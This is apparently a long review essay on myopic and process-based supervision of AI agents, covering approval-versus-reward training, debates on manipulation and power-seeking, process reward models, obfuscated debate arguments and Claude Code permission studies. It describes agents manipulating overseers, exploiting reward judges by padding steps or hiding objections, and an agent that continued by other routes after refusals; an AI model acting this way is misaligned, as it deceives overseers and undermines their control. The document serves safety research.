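A myopic agent trained on the approval asks for the figures, because asking has an approval of 9 and guessing has 6. An ordinary agent trained on the reward adds up both steps, getting 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for asking and 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 for guessing, so it also asks. The totals match the original approvals because the conversion subtracts in advance what the best next step will add.

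So if an approval function makes a long, harmful plan optimal, giving the agent feedback one step at a time offers no protection. But the conversion doesn't show that the two kinds of training are equally likely to go wrong in practice. That depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. A reply to Ngo applies the conversion to an approval function that gives every action a random number. The resulting behaviour is also optimal under some reward, but nobody would expect it to include a bid for power.

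The conversion also doesn't show how hard each task is to learn. Ngo accepts that an agent would learn faster from approval than from the converted reward, because with the reward it has to work out which earlier steps deserve credit.

### Approving whatever leads to more berries

Ngo next argues that a useful approval function has to take an action's later effects into account. An agent rewarded for the number of berries it collects has a reason to acquire land and money and to avoid being switched off, since all of these help it collect berries. If the reward instead comes from an overseer who rates each action by how many berries she expects it to lead to, and her forecasts are right, she will rate the same steps highly. An overseer who ignored later effects would be safer, but she couldn't train the agent to do anything that takes preparation.

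The overseer can also forecast wrongly. Ngo gives the example of an agent that writes bestselling novels. To prevent it from manipulating its overseer, the developers let it write only one paragraph at a time and have her rate each one. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda she imagines influences her, and she rates the opening a little higher. Training then reinforces planning to manipulate her, even though she has seen only one paragraph.

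She might instead foresee that there will be propaganda without imagining the wording. But then she can't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell, so she has to analyse it more closely.

This example requires an unusually good forecaster. Ngo accepts that an overseer may not be able to predict the text well enough to be manipulated by it, but he thinks she then could not teach the agent demanding work either. To train an agent to build a rocket, she would have to recognize that a particular bolt is the right one months before the rocket needs it. Ngo expects engineering to depend on exact details even more than persuasion does, so he doubts that she could forecast well enough to teach rocket building without also forecasting well enough to be manipulated by the propaganda.

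The comparison is less convincing if the overseer can judge the bolt by general standards, such as whether it meets the specification. She then doesn't have to imagine the finished rocket, and the check wouldn't expose her to propaganda.

Ngo also thinks supervising by forecasting takes a lot of work. When an agent sends an email, an overseer in ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding it, whereas a myopic overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. AlphaGo learned from a simple signal for winning, and Ngo estimates that its development would have taken years or decades longer if people had first needed to understand the advantages of each move.

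### How much harm a small error does

Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the MONA paper, accepted the conversion and agreed that having to give approval would seriously handicap people who could specify a reward correctly. He defended myopic training on the grounds that people can't specify one correctly. He argued that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, which small errors in approval are unlikely to do.

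One of his examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to drive in circles because that increased its reward. A person rating the agent's actions would not have approved. Similarly, if the berry-collecting agent tried to take over the world, its overseer would see what it was doing and disapprove.

Ngo replied that an overseer who can notice bad behaviour while giving approval could also notice it while giving rewards, if she watched as carefully. He agreed that myopic training forces her to keep watching, but doubted that anyone would give up so much for that benefit. He also objected to measuring an error by the number of situations it affects, because a small flaw in how she forms judgements can distort many of them.

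Ngo and Shah disagree partly about how people judge actions. Ngo expects an overseer of a capable agent to predict the outcome of each action and rate that. In that case, she might as well wait and rate the real outcome. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and Shah doubts that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes.

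If Shah is right, approval contains information that a reward for outcomes lacks. The claim is more plausible for steps that look bad in themselves, such as killing someone, than for the early steps of a scheme that looks like ordinary work. An overseer has no rule of thumb against opening a second electricity account. The overseer in the earlier example gave that step a low rating only because she saw no use for it.

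Shah's defence also depends on the overseer being more capable than the agent, which he hopes to achieve with AI assistants, as in amplification. He conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself probably has to focus on consequences, and that myopic training may then be little better than ordinary training.

### Whether the errors have to line up

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that a dangerous course of action would require many approvals to go wrong in a coordinated way. He compared an agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of how much fun he has in a day with one that maximizes his approval of each action as a step towards a fun day. He expected the first to seize power. The second would need his separate approval for each step towards power, and he described those judgements as nearly independent.

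A calculation shows how much depends on that word. If a dangerous plan takes ten steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring each one, independent errors would lead her to favour all ten only once in 10 billion cases. But if a single mistaken forecast determines all ten ratings, and the chance of that mistake is 10%, she favours the whole plan in one case out of ten. (In the earlier error calculation a single mistake was enough to spoil a run, whereas this plan needs all ten.)

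Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the overseer rates every action on whether it will lead to a fun day. If she believes that giving the agent more power would make the day more fun, she will rate every step that brings it power more highly.

Turner asked why manipulating the overseer should lead to power, since an agent can mislead someone without seeking power. Ngo answered, as he had about the berries, that power helps to achieve whatever the overseer values, so steps that gain power will score well under an accurate forecast. The overseer could refuse to approve of unauthorised power, but a designer who was equally good at noticing it could also penalise it in a reward function. Turner thought this was probably their real disagreement.

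Ngo is right that one forecast can influence many ratings. But the forecast has to predict the attractive result without showing the overseer how the agent will get it, as in the earlier example of the consultant. If she also applies fixed rules, such as never giving an agent access to its own logs, the forecast doesn't affect the judgements she bases on those rules.

Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, raised an exception to Ngo's argument. If an agent learns only to imitate what its overseer would do, nobody rates its actions by their consequences, so it gains nothing from a manipulative plan that the overseer wouldn't carry out herself. Ngo called this reasonable but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods.

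Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic thinking, though both thought such thinking would be valuable if someone could achieve it. Shah didn't count myopic thinking among the main benefits of myopic training. Ngo ended up in favour of adding some myopic supervision to a mostly ordinary training process.

### Local incentives

Responding to the example of the novel in the 2025 interview with Filan, David Lindner accepted that the best policy under myopic training might still carry out a harmful plan in several steps. But he thought training was much less likely to arrive at such a policy, because the early steps of a bad plan bring no extra reward unless the overseer already likes them. He said Ngo's argument starts with a model that is already planning against its overseer.

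Filan wasn't sure that short-horizon training has to prevent the kind of harm a long-horizon plan could cause. He imagined an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to produce a slightly toxic one that would make its overseer feel pleasantly woozy. The overseer predicts that she would approve of the result while woozy, so she approves it now. Because a slightly more toxic chemical earns a little more reward, the system can reach a harmful result through small changes without having planned anything.

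Lindner did not object to the logic of this story. He said the future outcome leaks into the present approval, as it did in the loan experiment with the untrained copy. He added that someone who sees a prediction that she will take a drug and then approve of it is likely to be more sceptical than someone who has already taken it. So even an imperfect forecast may be safer than a rating given afterwards, but this doesn't help if she can't tell from the forecast what has gone wrong.

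Lindner's reply is about what training is likely to find rather than what is optimal. The MONA experiments support him for hacks that the overseer doesn't foresee. But they all tested the agent on the kind of task it had trained on, so they provide little evidence about whether it had acquired longer-term aims.

### When an outer loop rewards the long run

An agent's learning rule may be myopic while another part of the training process isn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made a step earlier.

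| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward than cooperating at the present step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With the discount γ set to zero, the agent should ignore the next step and defect.

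Simple learners did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, and the rewards hadn't changed. But with large populations, they often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the population-based training copied them.

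This happened even when the outer loop made its comparison after every step, so it could not reward results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its present reward tends to be higher.

The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. A test of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, again set γ to zero. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually gets a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so it may fail to learn that defecting is better at any given moment. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Setting the discount to zero is therefore not always enough to make behaviour myopic.

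Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in this game, because the benefits of each learner's cooperation then went to another learner. This method didn't work well in a second experiment, which simulated a news service whose recommendations changed its readers' interests. There the outer loop made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made the readers' interests change faster.

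The systems were very small, and the researchers designed the game so that any learner with an incentive to cooperate would easily find out how. But selecting systems by their long-run results is common. A company might train ten agents with MONA and keep the one that cuts the electricity bill most over a whole year. If one agent happens to achieve the largest cut by opening second accounts and moving meters to them, the company will keep it, although no training step rewarded opening an account. Choosing one agent from ten is much weaker selection than repeated copying within a large population, but it becomes stronger if the company bases the next ten agents on the winner.

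### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to prove that a highly intelligent agent would have no ambitions beyond its present task. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The operator can open the door, but the episode ends before it opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero.

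BoMAI plans only for the reward of the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is planning for. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it. BoMAI is less myopic than a MONA agent because it plans across a whole episode, which can contain many steps.

This reasoning describes BoMAI's real situation, but BoMAI acts on what it has learned about that situation. It might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the past as well as the correct one does. Cohen and colleagues warn that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The warning also applies to the MONA theorem, which is about the incentives in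 such a diagram.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing BoMAI's theories for the memory they need to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that also tracks outside events. They prove that as the penalty increases, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

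The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers from the start. This makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because it has to simulate the whole world many times over.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that would give BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is indirect: among successful game-playing programs, those built for larger environments used more memory.
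- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even with all of these, the theorem covers only the long run and gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later presentation of the result, offers only informal arguments about the period before then.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee good answers. BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can recognize a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider it dangerous for BoMAI to deceive the operator, because people could notice the failure and adjust the system. But if the operator asks for a new medicine and patients take it, they may be harmed before anyone adjusts the system, even though the agent has no goals outside the room.

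### Evidence from language models

Short-horizon training doesn't have to limit a model to short work. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a language model that works on a problem in rounds, starting each one from a summary of its earlier reasoning. The training rewards each round separately but is meant to let the model keep improving over many rounds. According to the paper, these rewards suit the whole task when every round makes progress towards a correct solution. This is evidence about what such a model can do, but it doesn't show what the model aims at.

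Aims are harder to test. For a language model, an episode is usually one attempt at a task. If episodes don't affect each other, a model that cares about what happens after the current one may lose no reward for it, in which case training doesn't discourage it. But if copies of a model work on the same software and each is rewarded only for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others scores lower, and training discourages this.

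In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published a method that gives a model contrasting beliefs to measure whether it seeks reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains why a test might need to plant beliefs. If a model takes account of how people oversee it, it is hard to observe what it would do under other conditions. Researchers can instead make it believe, for example, that graders reward a certain behaviour, and then watch what it does.

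A test of this kind could show that a model does what the grader rewards, but not why. The model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and in the second case its aims could extend far beyond the episode. A contributor to the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that many people who heard about the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, found it less worrying because they assumed the model sought reward only within the episode. Showing that a model seeks reward wouldn't confirm that assumption.

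Even a model that cares only about reward may plan beyond the end of the episode. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has considered what would happen if someone calculated and gave a reward long after the model had acted. A model that expected this and cared about it would have a reason to please people or other AI systems that had no part in its training.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* tested whether training models on tasks that rewarded cheating would lead to broader dangerous tendencies. The models seemed to learn to pursue apparent success, but mostly on tasks similar to those in training. This is some evidence against the idea that rewarding bad behaviour readily gives a model ambitious goals, though the experiment didn't compare short training horizons with long ones.

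A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for single steps and the other for whole attempts. It would then let both give up some reward now for a gain after the episode ends, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used. The result could still be hard to interpret, because language models learn from human writing, which often describes people making sacrifices for the future. A model might cooperate with its later self only because it was imitating them.

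## Supervising the process instead of the outcome

MONA changes which rewards count but leaves the agent's internals as they are. A more ambitious proposal is to build a system from steps that people understand, so that they can trust its work because each part does the right thing. In 2022, Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*.

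Ought describes a range of systems. At one end, developers tune all the parts together to improve the final result, and nobody has to know what any part does. At the other end, people break the task into smaller ones they understand, and supervise each one directly. Engineers had to trust the James Webb Space Telescope in this second way, based on their understanding of its modules and deployment plan, because they couldn't learn from a series of earlier launches.

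One of Ought's examples is an AI system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor considers good in advance, after examining them thoroughly with AI tools. In a mixed version, the supervisor's judgement narrows the choice to several actions that look equally good, and a predictor of long-term results picks one. This may bring back some of the danger of the outcome-based version, because if one of those actions makes money in a way the supervisor hasn't noticed, the predictor will tend to pick it.

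Ought's first argument for supervising the process is that some important tasks have no results to learn from. Nobody can wait 30 years to train a system on whether a vaccine forecast was right. But results are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos, so outcome-based training will make AI systems good at those first.

The second argument is that supervising the process is safer. Any measure of results is only a proxy for what people want, and the easiest way for a capable system to raise the measure may be to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions. People don't have to rely on such a measure if they understand what each part is for and why it does its job well.

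Both arguments depend on dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and Ought calls this the fundamental problem. Ought also expected strong pressure to train the whole system on a single measure, because doing so can almost always improve that measure. After such training, the parts may no longer do what their designers intended.

### Two experiments with mathematics problems

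Mathematics allows a clean comparison of process and outcome supervision because a computer can check the answer and a person can check the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They counted wrong final answers and had people look for faulty reasoning behind the right ones.

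The researchers trained a language model either to imitate worked solutions written by people or to reach correct final answers by any reasoning. The model then wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network that learns to score the first network's solutions.

| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
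|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but when training rewarded answers, more of the right ones came from faulty reasoning. Asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day, the model correctly answered 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% could be anything from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

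The reward model trained only on final answers judged steps quite well. Its judgments matched people's verdicts on 85% of steps and matched the labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this finding may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

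Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, turned to MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a process reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct. The score for a whole solution was the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

so a solution with 20 steps that each scored 0.99 would get 0.82. When this reward model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, it solved 78.2% of a representative set of 500. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote.

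The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it on a smaller scale with identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Supervising steps still worked better. It also did better on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, scoring 72.9% compared with 63.8% for supervising outcomes.

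In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that process supervision has a safety benefit because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment didn't test this, because the labels were used to train only the reward model, and the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the reward model's scores. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), Pan and colleagues did train a solution-writing model on rewards for its steps. Its accuracy rose on grade-school problems but fell on the MATH benchmark.

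### The return to rewarding answers

By 2025, a prominent line of work had returned to rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero to reason by rewarding correct answers and a prescribed format, both checked by simple rules. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in its work on the related model R1 but abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a model would inevitably come to exploit a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports such exploitation of a reward model for helpfulness.

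OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its reasoning models o1 and o3. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the belief that OpenAI rewarded both steps and answers, but bases this on the company's published research.

Work on step-level rewards has continued, and much of it now concerns agents. *PRO-CUA* (2026) applies process rewards to agents that operate computers, and *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) to agents that analyse data. A simple rule is seldom enough to judge the results of these tasks.

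Many of these reward models no longer judge what Lightman's labellers judged, which was whether a step was correct and reasonable. In the textbook's definition, the score for step k is

r_k = P(correct final answer | the problem and steps 1 to k)

which is a forecast of the outcome. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common way to produce these scores without human labels. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75.

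This does little harm in mathematics if faulty steps rarely help reach the correct answer. When applied to an agent, it is the outcome-based approval that MONA rules out, and it would give a high score to opening the second electricity account.

A model trained to judge reasoning can also give high scores to reasoning that only looks good. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, using only the scores from process reward models as the training signal. Accuracy stayed below 4%, which is unsurprising for such a small model, but the scores rose above 0.9 out of 1. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the rise in scores to style.

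One of the two judges the researchers studied encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other encouraged solutions with so little content that they contained hardly any errors, and it often still gave a solution a high score when the researchers paired it with an unrelated problem.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, got better results by having a language model judge each step 16 times and training a reward model on the majority verdicts. A model trained with this reward model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for right answers. But the reward was a single verdict on the finished solution, which the reward model gave after going through the steps and writing out its reasons. Without the written reasons, the average was only 44.1%.

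Their model also learned to exploit the rewards, for example by inflating the number of steps. One reward depended partly on the share of steps that were correct. If a solution has one mistake in five steps, 80% of its steps are correct, and adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises that to 95% without removing the mistake. More generally, training a model against a reader of its reasoning can teach the model to hide whatever the reader would object to.

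### Why valid inferences add up and permitted actions may not

Even a perfect judge of steps could guarantee less about an agent's work than about a proof. A step in a proof is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the lines it relies on are true. If the assumptions are true and every step is valid, then every line is true, including the last. Someone can therefore certify a 10,000-line proof by checking each line against the ones it cites, without knowing where the argument is heading.

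Two actions that are each permitted may not be permitted together. For example, a patient might be allowed to take either of two medicines but not both. Proofs differ in this respect, because a proof of A and a proof of B together prove "A and B".

One reason is that an agent's later actions can change the situation in which an earlier approval made sense. A line in a mathematical proof, once proven, stays proven whatever follows it. But sharing an empty folder with a contractor stops being harmless if the agent later copies customer records into it.

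Actions can also be hard to take back. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. Undoing a step in a written solution means crossing it out, which isn't possible for an agent that has signed a contract or deleted the only backup.

Each step an agent takes can preserve the existence of a safe way to continue, as each step of a proof preserves truth. But to check that a safe way still exists, an overseer may need to predict other people's behaviour, whereas a proof can be checked from its text alone.

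So checking every step establishes different things in the two fields. If a computer has checked every line of a formal proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, though it may not be the theorem anyone needed. If people have checked every step of an informal solution, the result probably follows, but this becomes less likely as the solution gets longer. If an overseer has checked every step of an agent's work, we know only that each step met the standard the overseer applied to it, and the agent may still have overspent a budget or exposed a secret.

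Even in mathematics, correct steps don't always solve the problem. In an early phase of the work by Lightman and colleagues, labellers chose among possible next steps, and each solution continued from a step they had accepted. Many solutions got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable remarks that made very slow progress. Schneider found a similar limit for monitors, which can prevent bad steps but can't ensure that the work gets done.

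Uesato and colleagues didn't expect their results to carry over fully beyond mathematics. There, rewarding right answers also encourages sound reasoning, because unsound reasoning usually gives wrong answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome being rewarded. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Uesato and colleagues favour judging individual actions in such cases, for the same reason as Farquhar and colleagues. They also note that decisions that look innocuous can have large effects in aggregate. They raise this as a problem for monitoring outcomes, but it is equally a problem for an overseer who judges each decision separately.

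### When nobody can find the faulty step

A long argument can also fail without anyone being able to say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in tests of debate with human participants. Two debaters argued for different answers to a physics problem, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake.

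Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors, though nobody knows what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. He picks a number X and splits his claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. His honest opponent knows that at least one part is false, but she couldn't reliably say which without being able to find the factors.

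Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the judge could see that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist. But they give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both

A

and

if A, then F.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, and however often he repeats this, exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

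An honest argument can be just as long, and a single error might ruin it too. The judge then sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater calls a complicated argument sound, the other says it must contain an error somewhere, and the judge has found no error in the steps she has checked.

Valid steps still make a valid proof, and an overseer who correctly checked all 1,024 claims would find the false one. The problem arises when an argument is too long to check in full and she relies on someone else to point out the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust such an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They think that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Experts often know things from long experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could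 verify.

The problem also affects amplification and Ought's proposal, because both divide a question into smaller ones. In a comment on the post, Barnes explains that a bad division includes questions the model can't answer. Without going through the entire tree of questions, people can't always tell a bad division that gives a wrong answer from a good division that gives a right one.

Researchers have since looked for debate rules that don't require the honest side to find the flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) relates the problem to doubly-efficient debate, a mathematical model of debate. A 2025 proposal called prover-estimator debate addresses the problem directly. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), earlier rules let a dishonest debater, with little effort, force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem.

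In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, divides a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example with A, the estimator can give each statement an even chance while denying that both are true, without knowing which one is false. If the prover doesn't know which one is false, it has no good way to show that the estimates are wrong.

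The guarantee for honest provers applies only when the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. An honest prover with only a fragile argument may therefore fail to establish a true claim. The proof doesn't establish how many of the claims that matter in practice have a stable argument. An agent's overseer could as a result refuse sound plans as well as unsound ones.

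### Whether each step is just a smaller outcome

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic doubt in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He was discussing a version of the idea he had heard from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, and he later noted that this version is also called MONA. In this version, the agent thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. Auditors rate a small sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out.

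Each printed proposal is itself the outcome of thinking that may have lasted for hours and that nobody can read, so people who follow the proposals see only part of the process. Ought's version seems to offer some protection, because it would keep the unreadable part of each step small. Byrnes agrees that this would reduce the danger but doubts that an agent allowed so little thinking could accomplish much.

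Byrnes accepted that Karnofsky's method keeps training from rewarding an agent for small, unnoticed gains in power. Such rewards might make the agent steadily bolder. The agent would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky argued that this tendency isn't the kind that leads to a loss of control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more about what the agent would come to want. Byrnes expects an agent good at predicting audits to form expectations about the future, and probably preferences about it too. Karnofsky concedes that this could happen but thinks it is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results.

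Byrnes's strongest objection is that supervising the process makes the agent less capable. Suppose an agent is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. The agent's only goal is to pass the audit, so the auditor has to recognize this as the one useful email among thousands that look similar, not just confirm that it is reasonable. Byrnes thinks she might have to redo much of the project to know enough.

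He sees the same difficulty when an agent proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is really unsure, so training favours purchases that seem informative to her, even if they would teach the agent nothing.

These objections assume that future agents will learn mainly by reinforcement, and Byrnes says they may not apply to language models. A model that has learned from human writing may approach a project much as people do, even if no reward encourages it to finish. An auditor's ratings can also be useful even if she doesn't identify the single best step.

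Lightman and colleagues found that supervising the steps improved results in mathematics. This fits Byrnes's expectation that it would worsen results only slightly, or even improve them, for the systems of 2023, and would worsen them more as systems became more capable. Lightman's labellers also had an easier job than the auditor of the aeroplane project, because they could read the whole problem and every earlier step, and they knew the correct final answer.

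## What people catch when they approve actions one at a time

Lightman's labellers only had to judge steps, but a developer who approves a coding agent's actions is usually trying to get other work done and may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Several 2026 studies give some idea of how much people in this position catch.

### What an approval prompt asks

With manual approval, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about actions of that kind. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading files or searching text, since neither changes anything.

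After a refusal, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

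Most prompts give the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual prompt in current products shows the raw command on a single line, and some products ask only "Allow this action?" Even a programmer who can read the command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems. Such uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and in 80, including a few of the same reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

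*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command per person

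Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the same post from August 2026. In March, Anthropic put the figure at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people are reading the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To test whether people are reading, someone has to plant a command that a careful reader would refuse.

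Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier. The table shows how often the testers and the classifier agreed, calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

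| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the testers added almost nothing. If an agent proposed one such command in every 1,000 steps, a person who missed 86% of them would let at least one through in about 35% of 500-step runs, by the earlier formula for accumulated error.

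Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so by that stage the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would show whether they were. It also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the dangerous command. If the timing depended on how people worked, those who had seen 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

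Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to justify making automatic approval the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the commands were meant to be obvious and the testers still approved more than five in six of them.

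However, the test measured only whether people notice one bad command. Participants could see what was wrong without remembering an earlier step, whereas an approver would need to remember one to see the problem with the contractor's invitation to a folder of customer records.

### The automatic approver

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, which is a language model.

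The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't, or the results of the actions, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

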